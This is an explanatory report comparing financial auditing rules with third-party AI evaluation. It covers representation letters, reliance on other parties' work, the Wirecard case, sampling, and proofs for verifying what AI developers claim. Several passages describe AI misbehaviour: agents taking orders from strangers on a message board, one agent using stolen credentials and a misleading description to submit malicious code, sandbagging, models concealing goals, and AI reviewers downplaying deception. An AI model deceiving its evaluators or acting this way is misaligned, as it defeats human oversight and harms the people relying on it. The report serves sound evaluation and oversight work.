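**Duty to update.** Auditors can get updated statements more easily than AI evaluators because they normally come back every year. AI evaluators often assess a model only once, and developers have discovered errors in their training months after release. Under AS 2805, when a company wants to reuse a former auditor's old report alongside newer accounts, the auditor should first get an *updating letter* in which managers state whether they have learned of anything that would change their earlier statements. An evaluator could require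 a similar letter before a developer cites an old evaluation in support of a new model.

Repeated assessments would also make updating easier, because an evaluator can ask each returning company whether any of its earlier answers turned out to be wrong. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second risk assessment exercise, from August to October 2026, after the one in February and March that led to its Frontier Risk Report.

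When managers refuse to sign the written statements, the auditor's opinion has to reflect the refusal. METR, by contrast, let the companies in its first exercise leave silently at any point before they had approved the use of their non-public information. The published report covers four companies, and readers can't tell from it whether a fifth took part and then left. METR disclosed the option to leave silently and said it offered it partly because it depends on good working relationships with the companies. It also acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

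An evaluator could come closer to the auditing rule by publishing the list of statements it requested and marking those the developer did not confirm. This would matter most for the item in METR's checklist about whether the developer has withheld anything essential. A developer that won't confirm it has withheld nothing essential is in much the same position as a manager who won't confirm that the auditor has seen everything relevant, so the evaluator arguably shouldn't publish an overall conclusion.

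Rule 13b2-2 protects the audits of financial statements that companies must file with the SEC. A developer that misled METR about how it trained a model would not break this rule, though some AI laws separately prohibit certain false statements about risk. The developer would mainly risk damage to its reputation if someone discovered the deception.

Legal penalties could also make developers less forthcoming. When the SEC was extending its rule, some commenters warned that it would make customers and suppliers less open with auditors. The SEC replied that it had for many years been taking action against people who negligently misled auditors, and that the rule should make audits more credible. That is a good answer for financial audits, which public companies can't avoid, but it is less convincing for METR's voluntary evaluations, because a developer whose lawyers dislike the questions can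 decline to take part. After evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, but that it valued being able to try out such arrangements without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

The checklist is better than a standard representation letter in one respect. METR asks the developer to explain briefly why it can confirm each assumption, which gives the evaluator something to question. Signers of the PCAOB's model letter mostly just confirm a list of facts. METR's follow-up questions about Opus 4 led Anthropic to look further and correct its answer, which it might not have done if it had only been asked to sign.

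The checklist would also be better with an agreed materiality limit in place of words like "drastically", which OpenAI used in its statement about performance-improving techniques. METR and the developer could agree in advance, for example, that the developer must disclose anything that raises a model's score by more than a tenth. The developer should have to disclose any deliberate attempt to make a model look less capable than it is, however small the effect, just as no materiality limit applies to fraud by managers.

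## What do auditing rules say about using other people's work?

A representation letter covers only what managers tell the auditor. Much of the other evidence in an audit is other people's work. The finance department prints a list of unpaid invoices, an internal auditor counts the stock, a surveyor values the buildings, and a firm in Singapore audits the Singapore subsidiary. The auditor can use all of this, but how much checking it needs depends on who did the work and how much influence the company had over them.

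The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, treats evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. It also treats evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained through someone else, and original documents as more reliable than copies. Collecting more evidence of the same kind can't make up for poor quality.

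### Information the company produced

Suppose an auditor uses a company's list of unpaid invoices to estimate how much customers will never pay. Under AS 1105, the auditor should test whether the list is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to ensure that it is. The auditor should also evaluate whether the list is precise and detailed enough for the estimate. The international standard, ISA 500, has almost the same requirement.

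To test accuracy, the auditor picks invoices from the list and compares them with the original documents. To test completeness, the auditor starts from a separate source, such as the warehouse's shipping records, and checks that every unpaid shipment is on the list. An auditor who only picks from the list could find every entry correct and still miss 300 invoices that somebody left off.

Wijk and colleagues ran this kind of completeness test by taking random messages from the OpenAI agents' message board and looking for the matching transcripts.

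Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 would not have met the precision requirement even if every answer had been accurate and complete, because the answer options were too coarse.

Testing the controls is often less work than testing the list. If software generates the list, the auditor can examine who can change the software and whether the company tests those changes, and then do fewer direct checks of the list. For an AI developer, this would mean examining the system that records test runs, including whether staff can delete a run without leaving a trace.

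A newer rule covers electronic documents that the company receives from outside and then gives to the auditor. For example, the finance department could alter a PDF of a bank statement before emailing it to the auditor. The auditor should find out where the company got such a document and how it handled it, and should test either whether the company changed it or the controls over how the company handles such documents. This rule applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to the PCAOB (2025).

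### Internal auditors

Many large companies employ internal auditors, who check the company's controls and report to its managers and board. They can be independent of the department they are checking but not of the company that pays them. The IAASB's *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* allows an outside auditor to use their work only if their position in the company adequately supports their objectivity, they are competent enough, and they work in a systematic and disciplined way, with quality control.

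The US equivalent is AS 2605, in *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*. Under it, the external auditor considers whether the head of internal audit has direct access to the board and whether the board oversees decisions about that person's employment. An internal auditor whom the finance chief can fire would find it hard to criticize the finance department. The external auditor also looks for policies that stop internal auditors from checking a department where they recently worked or where a relative has an important job.

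Some companies have staff who do similar checks without meeting these conditions. ISA 610 treats such checks as part of the company's controls, so the auditor has to test them like any other control.

Even when internal auditors meet all the conditions, ISA 610 requires the outside auditor to re-perform some of their work. Under AS 2605, the auditor should examine either some of the same items or similar items that the internal auditors did not examine, and compare the results. The two checks can reveal different problems. For example, re-counting the same 50 boxes of stock shows whether the internal auditors counted correctly, while counting 50 other boxes may also show that they sampled an unusually well-kept part of the warehouse.

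The auditor must make all the significant judgements itself, and must do more of the work directly as the risk or the amount of judgement involved rises. Under AS 2605, internal auditors' tests might be enough by themselves for a minor addition to the company's fixed assets, such as a new delivery van. But the auditor must directly test large, uncertain estimates of an asset's value and whether the company has disclosed its deals with related parties, however good the internal auditors are.

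Internal auditors can also work under the outside auditor's direction, which the standards call *direct assistance*. ISA 610 requires the company to agree in writing that it will not intervene in this work, and the internal auditors to agree that they will report any threat to their objectivity. But the PCAOB does not let internal auditors handle *confirmations*, in which an auditor asks someone outside the company, such as a bank, to confirm a fact. The outside auditor has to choose what to confirm, send the request and receive the reply.

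### Experts hired by the company or by the auditor

Few auditors can estimate how much gold is in a mine, so they use the work of geologists and other experts. The rules for using that work depend on who hired the expert.

Auditing rules treat an expert hired by the company as the company's expert, even if the expert works for a separate firm. Under AS 1105, the auditor should assess the expert's knowledge and skill, and whether the company could significantly affect the expert's judgement, for example through employment, money or contractual rights. The auditor should also test the data the company gave the expert, and evaluate the expert's methods and main assumptions. A reputable geologist can still overvalue a mine if the company supplied only its best drilling samples. ISA 500 similarly requires the auditor to evaluate a company expert's competence and objectivity, and whether the work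 is suitable as evidence.

An auditor has more control over the expert's work when the auditor hires the expert. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1210*, the auditor and the expert should agree on what the expert will do, including which of the company's data and assumptions the expert will test. The auditor then reviews the expert's report and can ask for more work if the findings don't support the conclusion. Experts on the audit firm's own staff fall under separate supervision rules, as the PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) explains.

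An expert hired by the auditor may still not be independent of the company. If the geologist also does a lot of business with the mining company, the auditor should do additional checks or find another geologist. If the geologist has little objectivity, the auditor should treat the work as if the mining company had hired the geologist.

ISA 620 is the international standard for auditors' use of their own experts. The auditor remains solely responsible for the opinion, and a clean report normally does not mention the expert. In January the IAASB (2026) amended the standard to fit a revised ethics code, which now has explicit requirements for using outside experts. The amended standard also requires auditors to consider whether the ethics rules they follow cover experts when deciding how much to check.

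### Other audit firms

Suppose a company has $10 billion in annual revenue, $2 billion of it from a foreign subsidiary that another firm audits. The main auditor has to decide how to treat the other firm's work.

Under the international standard, ISA 600 (Revised), the main auditor is solely responsible for the opinion on the whole group. It must direct and supervise the other firm and review that firm's work. The main auditor's report does not mention the other firm unless the law requires it, and any mention must make clear that the main auditor is still fully responsible for the opinion.

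US auditors can also take sole responsibility, but the PCAOB's *AS 1206* lets them divide it openly. The main auditor must then name the other firm in its report and state the size of that firm's portion, for example as a percentage of total assets and revenue. The standard's model wording begins "We did not audit the financial statements of B Company". It then gives the percentages the other firm audited, including 20% of revenue, and explains that the opinion, as far as it concerns B Company, relies solely on that firm's report.

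The main auditor can divide responsibility with another firm only if that firm confirms in writing that it is independent and licensed, and has issued its own report under the same PCAOB standards. If the main auditor doubts the firm's qualifications, it must itself audit the subsidiary, qualify or disclaim its opinion, or withdraw. Disclosing that it relied on the firm is not enough. The main auditor also can't divide responsibility with the company's internal auditors, who are not independent of the company.

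When the main auditor takes sole responsibility, it has a strong reason to check the other firm's work, but readers may not know that another firm was involved. When the firms divide responsibility, readers know whose work they are relying on, but no single firm is responsible for the whole opinion.

The current standards vary widely in age.

| Source of the work | International standard | US standard |
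|---|---|---|
| The company | ISA 500: periods beginning on or after 15 December 2009 | AS 1105: fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2010 |
| Internal auditors | ISA 610 (Revised 2013): periods ending on or after 15 December 2013 | AS 2605: periods ending after 15 December 1991 |
| Company's expert | ISA 500, as above | AS 1105, Appendix A: fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2020 |
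| Auditor's expert | ISA 620, as amended: periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 | AS 1210: fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2020 |
| Another audit firm | ISA 600 (Revised): periods beginning on or after 15 December 2023 | AS 1206: fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2024 |

Some of these rules may change soon. In August the IAASB (2026) proposed a revision of ISA 500 that would strengthen the requirements for evaluating whether information is relevant and reliable. It is taking comments until 15 December 2026, so the existing text still applies. The IIA, the professional institute for internal auditors, has asked the PCAOB to prioritise AS 2605, noting that the standard refers to an internal auditing framework that the profession has since completely replaced.

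### Service providers and their subcontractors

A company may hire another business to run its payroll or store its data. A provider with 500 customers can't easily let every customer's auditor examine its systems, so it hires one auditor to examine its controls and shares the report. In the United States these are called SOC reports, short for System and Organization Controls. A SOC 1 report covers controls that affect customers' financial statements, while a SOC 2 report covers matters such as security and privacy.

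The provider may use a subcontractor. For example, a payroll company might keep its records on a cloud company's servers. The SOC report can deal with the cloud company in one of two ways.

With the *inclusive method*, the report describes the cloud company's relevant controls and the auditor tests them along with the payroll company's. The cloud company has to cooperate, which includes providing its own written assertion about its controls.

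With the *carve-out method*, the report identifies what the cloud company does but expressly excludes its controls. It does list the controls the payroll company assumes the cloud company has, such as restricting who can enter its data centres. The auditor still examines how the payroll company monitors the cloud company, for example whether anyone reads the cloud company's own SOC report.

The carve-out method is convenient because a large cloud company has little reason to let in an auditor for each of its customers. But an auditor who needs assurance about the cloud company has to get it elsewhere, usually from that company's SOC report, which may carve out another subcontractor. If nobody reads the next report, the assumptions on the list remain untested, though a careful reader at least knows what they are.

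### How Wirecard's cash reached its auditor on paper

Wirecard was a payments company in the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. On 22 June 2020 it announced that €1.9 billion of its cash, about a quarter of its total assets, probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency three days later. The audit firm EY had approved its accounts for about a decade.

Wirecard claimed that partner companies, mainly in Asia and the Middle East, processed payments on its behalf. Its share of the proceeds supposedly went into bank accounts that a trustee in Singapore held for it. The trustee would therefore have been the bank's customer, and evidence about the money could pass from the bank to the trustee, then to Wirecard, and then to EY.

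The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY had not checked these balances directly with OCBC, the Singapore bank that supposedly held them, in its audits for 2016 to 2018. Instead, EY had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard. Only the bank could say independently what was in the account. Wirecard had engaged the trustee, though a letter from the trustee could look like outside evidence because it was a separate business. A Singapore court later convicted the trustee's director of falsifying documents about the balances.

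With direct confirmation, EY would have written to OCBC using contact details it had found itself, and OCBC would have replied to EY. If the money wasn't there, EY would probably have found out years earlier. OCBC might have refused to discuss the trustee's account without the trustee's permission. EY could then have asked the trustee for it, and a refusal would have been a good reason not to approve the accounts.

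By the time EY audited the 2019 financial statements, the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines under a new trustee. In June 2020 both banks said the documents showing these accounts were false, and EY declined to approve the financial statements. One of the banks, BDO, attributed a false document to a rogue employee. So an auditor seeking confirmation also has to make sure its request reaches someone with the authority to answer for the bank.

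In April 2020, before the collapse, the audit firm KPMG reported after a special investigation commissioned by Wirecard that it could not verify the revenue from the partner companies for 2016 to 2018, partly because it lacked documents. An investigator for the German parliament later concluded that EY had missed signs of fraud and had relied on executives' spoken assurances on some key questions. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator, APAS, found that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined EY's German firm €500,000, fined five individual auditors, and banned the firm from taking on new audits of public-interest companies for two years.

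Auditors traditionally considered cash easy to audit. The PCAOB's *The Auditor's Consideration of the Internal Audit Function*, the predecessor of AS 2605, gave the existence of cash as an example of a claim that might carry so little risk that the auditor need not test it directly. The current text no longer lists cash as an example. For fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025, the PCAOB requires auditors to confirm cash held by third parties or get equivalent evidence directly from a knowledgeable outside source.

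### How these roles map onto AI evaluation

A developer's safety team may be highly skilled and sincere, but the results of the dangerous-capability tests it designs and runs are still information that the company produced. If METR had followed the auditing standard AS 1105 when it relied on OpenAI's benchmark scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have compared some scores with the underlying runs and looked for runs that OpenAI had not mentioned. It would also have considered whether the benchmarks were detailed enough to distinguish a model that speeds up AI research from one that could automate it. Readers can't tell from METR's published summary whether it did any of this.

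**Internal reviewers.** Some developers have staff who review the safety team's work. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, for example, reviewed the company's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage. These teams are the closest equivalent to internal auditors, and an outside evaluator could apply the same three conditions to them by asking whether the team can take its concerns to the board, whether any member is reviewing a model they helped to train, and whether the team follows a written method.

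Even if a team meets these conditions, its work could not replace the evaluator's own tests on the most important questions. Auditing rules allow the least reliance on internal auditors where risk and subjectivity are high, and both are high when judging whether a model is hiding its goals. The team's work would be more useful for routine facts, such as whether staff ran every test on the final version of the model. The evaluator could repeat a few of the team's checks and accept the rest.

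Developers' staff sometimes also help evaluators directly. For example, an OpenAI researcher helped Wijk and colleagues with the message board entries. ISA 610 provides for such help only from internal auditors, and only with a written promise that the company won't intervene. An evaluator could ask the developer for the same promise.

**A contractor hired by the developer.** Suppose the developer of the invented model M had hired a security firm to run the 40 break-in tasks, and the firm reported that M solved 6. This is the work of a company's expert, so it is not independent evidence, even with the firm's name on the report. The evaluator would need to know which version of M the firm received, who chose the tasks and whether the developer could edit the report. The evaluator should ask the firm to send the report directly, since the developer may have changed any copy it passes on.

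The evaluator could hire its own security firm, but few firms have the necessary skills, and the good ones may already earn much of their income from AI developers. In that case, under the rule in AS 1210, the evaluator should do more checks or look for another firm. If the firm's objectivity is low, the evaluator should treat its findings as cautiously as if the developer had hired it.

A second outside evaluator, Apollo Research, tests AI models for deception. It examined an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4, a version saved partway through the model's development, and advised Anthropic against releasing that version. When METR later reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1, it had permission to discuss Apollo's observations.

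When a company changes auditors, the PCAOB's standard AS 2610 requires the new auditor to question the previous one before taking the job. The previous auditor usually can't answer without the company's consent, and if the company refuses, the new auditor has to ask why and consider what the refusal implies. AI evaluators who work under non-disclosure agreements are in a similar position, because the developer can decide whether they may discuss their work with each other. By the same reasoning, METR would have had a reason to worry if Anthropic had refused to let it discuss Apollo's observations.

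The new auditor can use the previous auditor's records to plan its work but can't cite them as part of the basis for its own opinion. The same rule seems right for Apollo's observations. They gave METR a reason to look closely for deception, but evidence about an early checkpoint can't show how the released model behaves, because Anthropic continued to train it.

METR could not have divided responsibility with Apollo in the way that AS 1206 allows, even if Apollo had tested the final model. AI evaluators have no licensing body and no common professional standards under which Apollo could have issued a report. An evaluator that wants to use another's findings therefore has to check them and take responsibility for the whole conclusion, or state that its conclusion does not cover the part those findings address.

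Evaluators can also share a source without noticing. Suppose a second evaluator tests M for deception and finds none, but relies on the developer's statement that it never trained M against its chain of thought. If that statement is false, it undermines both evaluations. Two audit firms that examine different subsidiaries are less exposed to this problem, because each has to test its own subsidiary's records.

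It is also hard to state how much of an AI evaluation came from another party. A financial auditor can use a percentage of revenue. In M's case, the developer supplied three of the five facts behind the conclusion, but 60% would understate how much the evaluator relied on the developer, because the evaluator's own two measurements also depend on the developer's statement about the chain of thought.

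## How can an evaluator check and weigh what it is told?

A financial auditor can insist on seeing a company's records, because a company that refuses won't get a clean audit opinion. An AI evaluator usually has to negotiate for each piece of evidence, so it needs to know which checks are worth asking for. Its options, from weakest to strongest, are asking follow-up questions, interviewing staff, tracing a claim to logs or code, drawing its own sample, repeating the work and, in a few cases, asking for a mathematical proof. The stronger checks require less trust in the developer, but they tend to cost more and work for fewer kinds of claim.

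### Follow-up questions

A follow-up question is most useful when it asks for a number or a method. A developer can answer "did training put pressure on the chain of thought?" from memory, but somebody has to check the records to answer "in how many episodes, and how did you count them?" When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, it asked for more detail in five areas, and one of these requests led Anthropic to correct its answer about training pressure.

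METR also asked Anthropic about its estimate of how much effective compute had grown between models. Anthropic at first shared little about its method, but later explained how it had estimated the gains from better algorithms. It also gave details on whether Opus 4's final score on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing software bugs, fit a projection from early in its reinforcement learning. METR still could not verify the estimate directly, but it could now check whether the figures were consistent with each other. Such a check can expose a careless answer, but it is much less likely to catch a mistaken belief that affects all the figures, since they all come from the company.

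### Interviews with staff

An evaluator can interview an employee and compare what the employee believes with the company's official answer. This works best if the employee hasn't seen the official answer, because otherwise they may repeat it.

After reading Anthropic's answers to the assurance checklist, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to check for possible misrepresentations. Anthropic posted an open call on Slack, its internal messaging system, for volunteers with relevant knowledge. METR could privately contact these volunteers and other employees to arrange one-to-one interviews. By the time it published its review, METR had managed to interview one employee. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between the checklist answers and what the employee believed.

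The design was good, but one interview shows very little. Suppose one in five of the relevant employees knew something that contradicted the checklist. A single interviewee, chosen at random, would have an 80% chance of not knowing it. METR would have needed 14 interviews for a 95% chance of reaching at least one employee who knew, or 59 if only one in 20 did. That employee would also have to be willing to talk about it. Volunteers may also differ from their colleagues, because an employee with a worry might be keen to speak to an outsider, or might prefer not to answer a call that the company had posted.

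METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the checklist answers. Anyone who knew an answer was wrong could then object, including people METR would never have thought to interview. But this leaves fewer employees to interview who haven't seen the answers, so an evaluator that wants to use both methods should do the interviews first.

Interviews can also turn up facts that nobody asked about. Wijk and colleagues interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth about the Hugging Face attack. One of them mentioned that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from strangers on a message board. This was out of scope for the investigators, but a later investigation could follow it up.

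### Tracing a claim to logs or code

Employees can be wrong about what their company's software does, as the accidental training on chains of thought showed. An evaluator who is told that the scoring software never read the chain of thought could ask for the code that assembles the software's input and a record of what the software received in some training episodes. The evaluator could then compare what the software should have received with what it did receive. The code has to be the version that ran during training, because the developer may have fixed a bug since.

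Outsiders can easily misread logs. Wijk and colleagues initially thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a phase of some project, and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. Reading logs on this scale is also expensive. In six days, they used roughly $400,000 of credits for running AI models, which OpenAI provided free. Few evaluators could afford that, so an evaluator may depend on the developer even for the computing resources needed to check it.

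A developer may not want outsiders to read its logs. One solution is a program that searches the logs and returns only the answer to an agreed question. Both sides can inspect the program first, the evaluator to check that it answers the right question and the developer to check that it reveals nothing else. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic recently demonstrated mutually inspected code, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The evaluator would still need some assurance that the program had run on the real and complete logs.

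### Drawing a sample

With its own random sample, an evaluator can calculate how likely it was to find a fault.

Anthropic first estimated that the scoring software could read the chain of thought in 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. If that was right, an evaluator who checked 100 random episodes would have a more than 99.9% chance of finding at least one with the fault (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰). If the fault affected only 0.01% of episodes, the chance would be about 1%.

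| Share of episodes with the fault | Chance that 100 random episodes include one | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | over 99.9% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

An evaluator who finds nothing in 100 episodes can therefore be fairly confident that the fault affects less than about 3% of all episodes, but not that it is absent. A sample of that size would be adequate for ruling out heavy pressure on the chain of thought, but almost useless for checking Redwood Research's worry about GPT-5.4 Thinking, which concerned perhaps 15 episodes per million.

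These figures assume that the evaluator samples from all the episodes, since a sample can't include episodes that a filter has already removed. They also assume that the evaluator recognises every faulty episode it checks. If the fault is rare and the evaluator recognises only half of the faulty episodes, it needs twice as many checks.

An evaluator can check far fewer episodes if it knows how faults tend to occur. A bug in scoring software usually affects every episode of a particular kind of task, and Anthropic's error was confined to three kinds. Suppose a developer uses 2,000 training environments, and a bug affects every episode in one small environment that supplies 0.01% of the total. The evaluator would need a purely random sample of about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of finding the bug, but it would be certain to find it by checking 2,000 episodes, one from each environment.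 It would need the full list of environments, which is probably easier for a developer to provide than the full set of episodes.

### Repeating the work

Re-performance is the strongest of the ordinary checks because the evaluator sees the result for itself. An outside evaluator can often repeat the part of the work that matters, but it cannot repeat a whole training run. OpenAI itself did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

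For example, the evaluator could test whether scoring software reads the chain of thought by replacing only that text in some stored episodes and scoring them again. An AI grader doesn't always give the same answer twice, so the evaluator would also need to rescore unaltered episodes for comparison. If scores change more for the altered episodes, the software is reading the chain of thought. This test requires the original software, including any AI models it used as graders.

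The evaluator's test materials also have to suit the claim being checked. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on MALT, its collection of examples of AI models misbehaving. After consulting Anthropic's researchers, it concluded that the test would probably not be useful, because the behaviours in MALT did not closely match those the monitors were meant to detect. That was probably the right decision, but METR relied partly on advice from the company whose monitors it would have tested.

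### What technical proofs can do in 2026

In principle, cryptography could remove much of the need for trust. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a piece of data that lets anyone verify that a specified computation took place, without revealing private inputs such as a model's weights. Checking the proof takes seconds at most, but producing it is difficult.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of *fine-tuning*, or additional training, takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. This is about a thousand times as long as the step itself, even though the method trains only a small add-on to the model. At that ratio, proving a month of training would take more than 80 years on the same hardware.

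Proving what a finished model wrote takes less computation. One system that Xia and colleagues cover can prove up to 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small, old model. At that rate, a transcript of a million tokens would take about four days. The vendor Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters, which would take about five hours for the same transcript. Such a proof would confirm which model produced the transcript, but not how the developer trained that model.

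Another approach is for the developer to prove a test score. In the method that Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose in *zkLLMPoT*, the developer first sends the auditor a *commitment*, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer runs the model on them and proves that this exact model got the score. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. Because the developer commits to the weights before seeing the questions, it can't adjust the model to them or quietly substitute another one. But by design, the proof doesn't cover how the developer trained the model, and a model that sandbags (deliberately underperforms) would still get a valid proof of its low score.

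*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) does address training, with a system that records fingerprints of the data and the model at every step as training runs. The system then replays a random 1% or so of the steps to check that each had the declared effect. Replay alone would catch a developer who tampered with 300 steps about 95% of the time, and the fingerprints make it harder to tamper with only a few. In tests on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the system detected nearly all insertions, removals and substitutions of data large enough to matter. It made training at most 19% longer in the main test of the largest model, a tiny slowdown compared with that of a zero-knowledge proof.

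However, these models are far smaller than frontier models, and the fast version of the system relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge or modify what this program does. Their system also might not have caught the errors that Anthropic and OpenAI made. In reinforcement learning, the recorded data would presumably include the score of each attempt. The record would then show, for example, that the model trained on a score of 0.3, but not that a grader had read the chain of thought before giving that score, unless the record also covered the grading software.

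Secure hardware is faster than zero-knowledge proofs, but evaluators have to trust the company that designed the chip. An account of the *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that such hardware usually offers limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and is typically unsuitable for the largest models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has designed a system for verifying how data centres use their computing power. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* says the system would randomly check records that the operator has committed to in advance. MIRI tentatively prefers to run these checks on computers with no outside network connection, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they mature.

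Current rules rely on developers to report even the amount of computing power they used for training, which is a much simpler fact than what the model learned. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a way for developers to prove this amount instead.

So no evaluator can currently get a proof that a developer trained a frontier model as it described. Some statements can never be proved this way, such as "We know of no reason to think the results are misleading", because they are about what people know rather than about a computation. But evaluators can already use commitments, which take little computation. A developer could send an evaluator a fingerprint of its complete list of training episodes before the evaluator chooses a sample. If the developer later removed an awkward episode, the list would no longer match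 the fingerprint.

### What a denial is worth

Even after these checks, an evaluator will usually have some answers it could not test. If a developer says there was no error in training, how much weight the evaluator should give that denial depends on whether the developer would have noticed one.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance of a particular error before it asks the developer. Out of 1,000 such cases, 100 would have the error. A developer that misses 80% of errors would wrongly deny 80 of them and rightly deny the error in the other 900 cases, so 80 of its 980 denials would be wrong, or about 8%. That is close to the original 10%, so the evaluator learns almost nothing from a denial. If the developer missed only 10% of errors, 10 of its 910 denials would be wrong, or about 1%.

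Both developers in this example are completely honest, and they may give identically worded answers. Dishonesty would make a developer's denials less reliable, as poor detection does. If the second developer hid a fifth of the errors it found, it would deny 28 of the 100 errors instead of 10, and about 3% of its denials would be wrong.

The result also depends on the evaluator's starting estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic have both found that scoring software could read the chain of thought of several of their models, so 10% may be too low for a developer that has never checked for this error. If the evaluator starts at 50% and the developer would miss the error 80% of the time, a denial still leaves a 44% chance that the error is there. A denial from OpenAI before it built its scanner was therefore much weaker evidence than one after a clean scan.

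An evaluator can estimate how much a developer misses by asking it to plant some known faults and count how many its staff or software find. In 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic test its monitors in a similar way, using incidents people had already identified or models researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. If a scanner finds 18 of 20 realistic planted faults, the evaluator has some basis for assuming that the scanner misses about 10%. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, so the true figure could be higher.

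Anthropic told METR that its whistleblowing policies covered the sabotage report and that it had received no reports of sabotage-related breaches of its safety policy. The lack of reports is reassuring only if employees would have noticed a breach and felt able to report it. An evaluator could ask how many reports of any kind the company receives, because a lack of sabotage reports means little if nobody ever uses the system.

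### How assumptions add up

An evaluation often depends on several untested statements. If it depends on five, each independently 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With ten, the number in METR's checklist, the chance would be about 60%. To be 95% confident that five such statements are all true, the evaluator would need to be about 99% confident in each.

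This does not mean the conclusion has a 23% chance of being wrong. The conclusion may not depend on every assumption, and it can be true even if part of the argument for it fails. But an evaluator that checks each statement separately and finds each one plausible can easily overlook how much doubt has accumulated.

The statements may also not be independent, particularly if one person supplied them all. Suppose an engineer answers five questions about training from the same general understanding of company policy. If that understanding is out of date, several answers could be wrong together. Such dependence can raise the chance that all five answers are true, from 77% to 95% in the extreme case where they are either all true or all false. But the evaluator then has one piece of evidence, not five, and if it finds one wrong answer, it should doubt the rest.

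A second source helps only if it would make different mistakes from the first. When the developer that misses 10% of errors denies an error, the chance that it exists is about 1%. If a second team that also misses 10%, independently of the developer, denies it too, the chance falls to about 0.1%. The chance stays at about 1% if the second team is only repeating what the developer told it.

Wijk and colleagues encountered this problem with the AI agents they used to read transcripts. One agent in the Hugging Face attack had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description, and the first summary did not make the deception clear. A second AI agent, asked to review the episode, showed the same bias more strongly. It suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the attacker had approval from the other agents on the message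 board.

### What to do about missing information

Every evaluator has to reach conclusions with some information missing. When Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's analysis of its own accidental grading of chains of thought, it described three ways to do this and reached a different conclusion with each.

- *Assume the best.* The missing information probably supports the developer's conclusion. On this basis, OpenAI's analysis looked very reasonable.
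- *Ignore undefended evidence.* The evaluator uses only the evidence it has, and gives no weight to assurances that come without support. OpenAI's analysis looked a bit worse, because in several places its staff said that something was fine without sharing why.
- *Assume the worst.* The developer has reported selectively in order to persuade. On this basis, the analysis was "absolutely not convincing".

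For example, one scenario that worried Redwood was that the model had learned never to mention power-seeking goals. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they thought this was unlikely, but they could not share their reasons. An evaluator who assumes the best would find this reassuring, one who ignores claims given without reasons would set it aside, and one who assumes the worst would suspect that the reasons were weak. Redwood's overall judgement came closest to the second approach.

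How the evaluator counts missing results can decide its conclusion. The evaluator of the invented model M calls the risk low if M solves fewer than 10 of 40 break-in tasks. Suppose the developer had reported only 35 of the 40, with 6 solved, without explaining the other five. M's score is 15% if the evaluator counts the missing five as failures, 17% if it leaves them out, and 27.5% if it counts them as solved, which is over the 25% limit.

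Assuming that any missing information would favour the developer is mainly useful for rejecting a safety claim quickly. If the claim fails even then, the evaluator doesn't need to request anything more. This assumption is a poor basis for endorsing a claim, because the developer would then do better by leaving out bad news than by reporting it.

Ignoring undefended evidence is a sensible default when the developer has a believable reason for withholding something, such as a trade secret, and no record of misleading people. But in the example of M, an evaluator who leaves out the five tasks is in effect assuming that they resemble the other 35, and they may be missing because they are different.

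Assuming the worst makes sense when an error would do serious harm, when the conclusion is close to a threshold, or when the developer could easily provide the missing information but won't. No developer can disclose everything, so an evaluator that always assumed the worst could almost never agree with one. But an evaluator can always work out the worst case. If M had solved 2 of the 35 tasks, it could have solved at most 7 of the 40, and the evaluator could call the risk low without knowing the other five results. With 6 solved, the total could be as high as 11, and the evaluator needs the missing results before it can call the risk low.

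## How far can auditing's rules be applied to AI evaluation?

Auditing's rules developed alongside laws that require companies to accept audits and that punish people who mislead auditors. AI evaluation has few such laws, so some of the rules may not work there. For example, an AI evaluator that refused to publish a conclusion might lose access to the next model.

### The case for borrowing

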